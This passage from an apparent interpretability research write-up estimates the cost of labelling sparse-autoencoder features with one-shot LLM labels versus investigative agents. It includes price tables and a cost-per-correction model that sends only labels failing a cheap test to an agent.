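All of this takes little compute for a small subject model. Running the corpus through Gemma-2-2B takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations (two per parameter for each token), or perhaps a minute or two on one data-centre GPU. A subject model 150 times larger would need a few hours, which would give someone who wanted to explain a handful of features a better reason to scan on demand.

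### One-shot labels at current prices

Paulo and colleagues estimated that a million one-shot labels would cost $200, which was probably somewhat low even at the time. They used 40 examples of 32 tokens for each feature, or 1,280 tokens before any instructions. At about $0.34 per million tokens, the price implied by their own scoring costs, the examples alone would cost more than $400 for a million features.

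Suppose a label takes 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, with little or no reasoning beforehand. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, so a million labels would cost $250. A discount for jobs that can wait up to eight hours would reduce this to $150. The same labels would cost $5,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $20,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

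These prices go out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A million labels from that model would have cost about $2,600 before the cut and $520 after.

Agents have also become cheaper to run. GPT-6 Luna costs exactly a tenth as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 for new input, stored input and output. With Luna, the Delphi-based agent would now cost between $0.04 and $0.17 per feature if it used the same number of tokens. Its explanations might not be as good, though, because weak explainers tend to gain less from experiments.

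### A whole dictionary

The table shows these costs multiplied by the number of features. It uses the measured or adjusted figures, and the DAFI and Claude Code rows include no discount for repeated input.

| Method | Per feature | 16,384 features | 1 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, GPT-6 Luna | $0.00025 | $4 | $250 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $100 | $6,100 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4, adjusted | $0.41 | $6,700 | $410,000 |
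| DAFI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.50 | $8,200 | $500,000 |
| Delphi-based agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39–$1.70 | $6,400–$27,900 | $390,000–$1.7 million |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.78 | $144,000 | $8.8 million |

A research group could afford to run most of these agents on one dictionary, but few could justify paying $0.50 per feature for a million features. The low-cost InterpAgent row is worse value than it appears, because GPT-4o mini's revisions did not clearly improve on its first answers.

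InterpAgent also took longer, at 176 seconds per feature compared with 7.4 seconds for a one-shot label. Processing one feature at a time, it would need 33 days for the dictionary and more than five and a half years for a million features. Running 100 agents in parallel would cut the time for a million features to about 20 days.

### Agents for the weak labels only

Many one-shot labels are already good, and an agent that investigates those features mostly spends money to confirm them. The alternative is to label every feature in one shot, run a cheap test on each label, and give the agent only the features whose labels fail. The cost of this policy depends on six quantities:

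- t, the cost of the test per feature;
- a, the cost of the agent per feature;
- p, the share of one-shot labels that are bad;
- s, the share of bad labels that the test flags;
- f, the share of good labels that it flags by mistake;
- r, the share of flagged bad labels that the agent corrects.

Agents sometimes replace a good explanation with a worse one, so let h be the share of flagged good labels that the agent spoils. The cost per corrected explanation, after subtracting the spoiled ones, is

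cost per correction = [t + a(ps + (1 − p)f)] / [psr − (1 − p)fh]

The one-shot labels themselves don't appear because every feature gets one anyway.

For p, we can use the 38% of Delphi's labels that failed at least one of the criteria set by Parkhamchuk and Payne. We assume the test costs $0.002 and the agent costs $0.50. Nobody has measured the other four quantities, so we also assume the test flags 70% of bad labels and 20% of good ones, and the agent corrects half of the bad labels it receives and spoils 5% of the good ones.

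| 16,384 features | Agent for flagged features | Agent for every feature |
|---|---|---|
| Features the agent investigates | 6,390 | 16,384 |
| Total cost | $3,200 | $8,200 |
| Corrections, minus spoiled labels | 2,080 | 2,610 |
| Cost per correction | $1.55 | $3.14 |

The mixed policy makes about 80% of the corrections that sending the agent to every feature would make, at 39% of the cost. For a million features, it would cost about $197,000 instead of $500,000. Its advantage grows when bad labels are rarer. If we count only the 18% of labels that were inaccurate about what activates the feature, the mixed policy costs $2.68 per correction, compared with about $10 for sending the agent to every feature.

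The result depends heavily on r. If the agent corrects only a fifth of the bad labels it receives, the mixed policy's cost per correction rises from $1.55 to $4.19. The correction rate could easily be that low, because a label may fail the test when the feature has no simple description, and an agent can't fix that. Flagged features will probably also take more rounds than average, so the agent may cost more than $0.50 on each.

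DAFI's results allow a rough check without the assumed rates. Its weaker input score rose for 88 of 250 features, so at $0.50 per feature, each improvement cost about $1.42. Some of those improvements were probably luck, but DAFI also produced output-side explanations for the same money.

Paulo and colleagues suggest the embedding score as a quick way to separate bad explanations from good ones. It cost $0.0005 per feature at their prices, but its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, fuzzing on 100 texts now costs about $0.002. Fuzzing is worth the extra money if it makes fewer mistakes. In the example, reducing the share of good labels flagged by mistake from 20% to 10% would save about $0.03 per feature in agent costs, roughly 15 times the price of fuzzing.

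Fuzzing against random texts would still miss many labels that are too broad. Activation coverage and boundary rejection would probably catch more of them, and neither needs a judge. Writing the texts for both scores with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.0003 at 300 input tokens and 500 output tokens, which is less than the embedding score cost.

A flagged feature could also get more one-shot labels before going to an agent. The 758,000 tokens that DAFI uses on one feature are enough for 36 one-shot labels, each with a fuzzing score. Ten more scored labels from GPT-6 Luna would cost about $0.02. They would pay for themselves if, for one flagged feature in 20, they included a label good enough to make the agent unnecessary.
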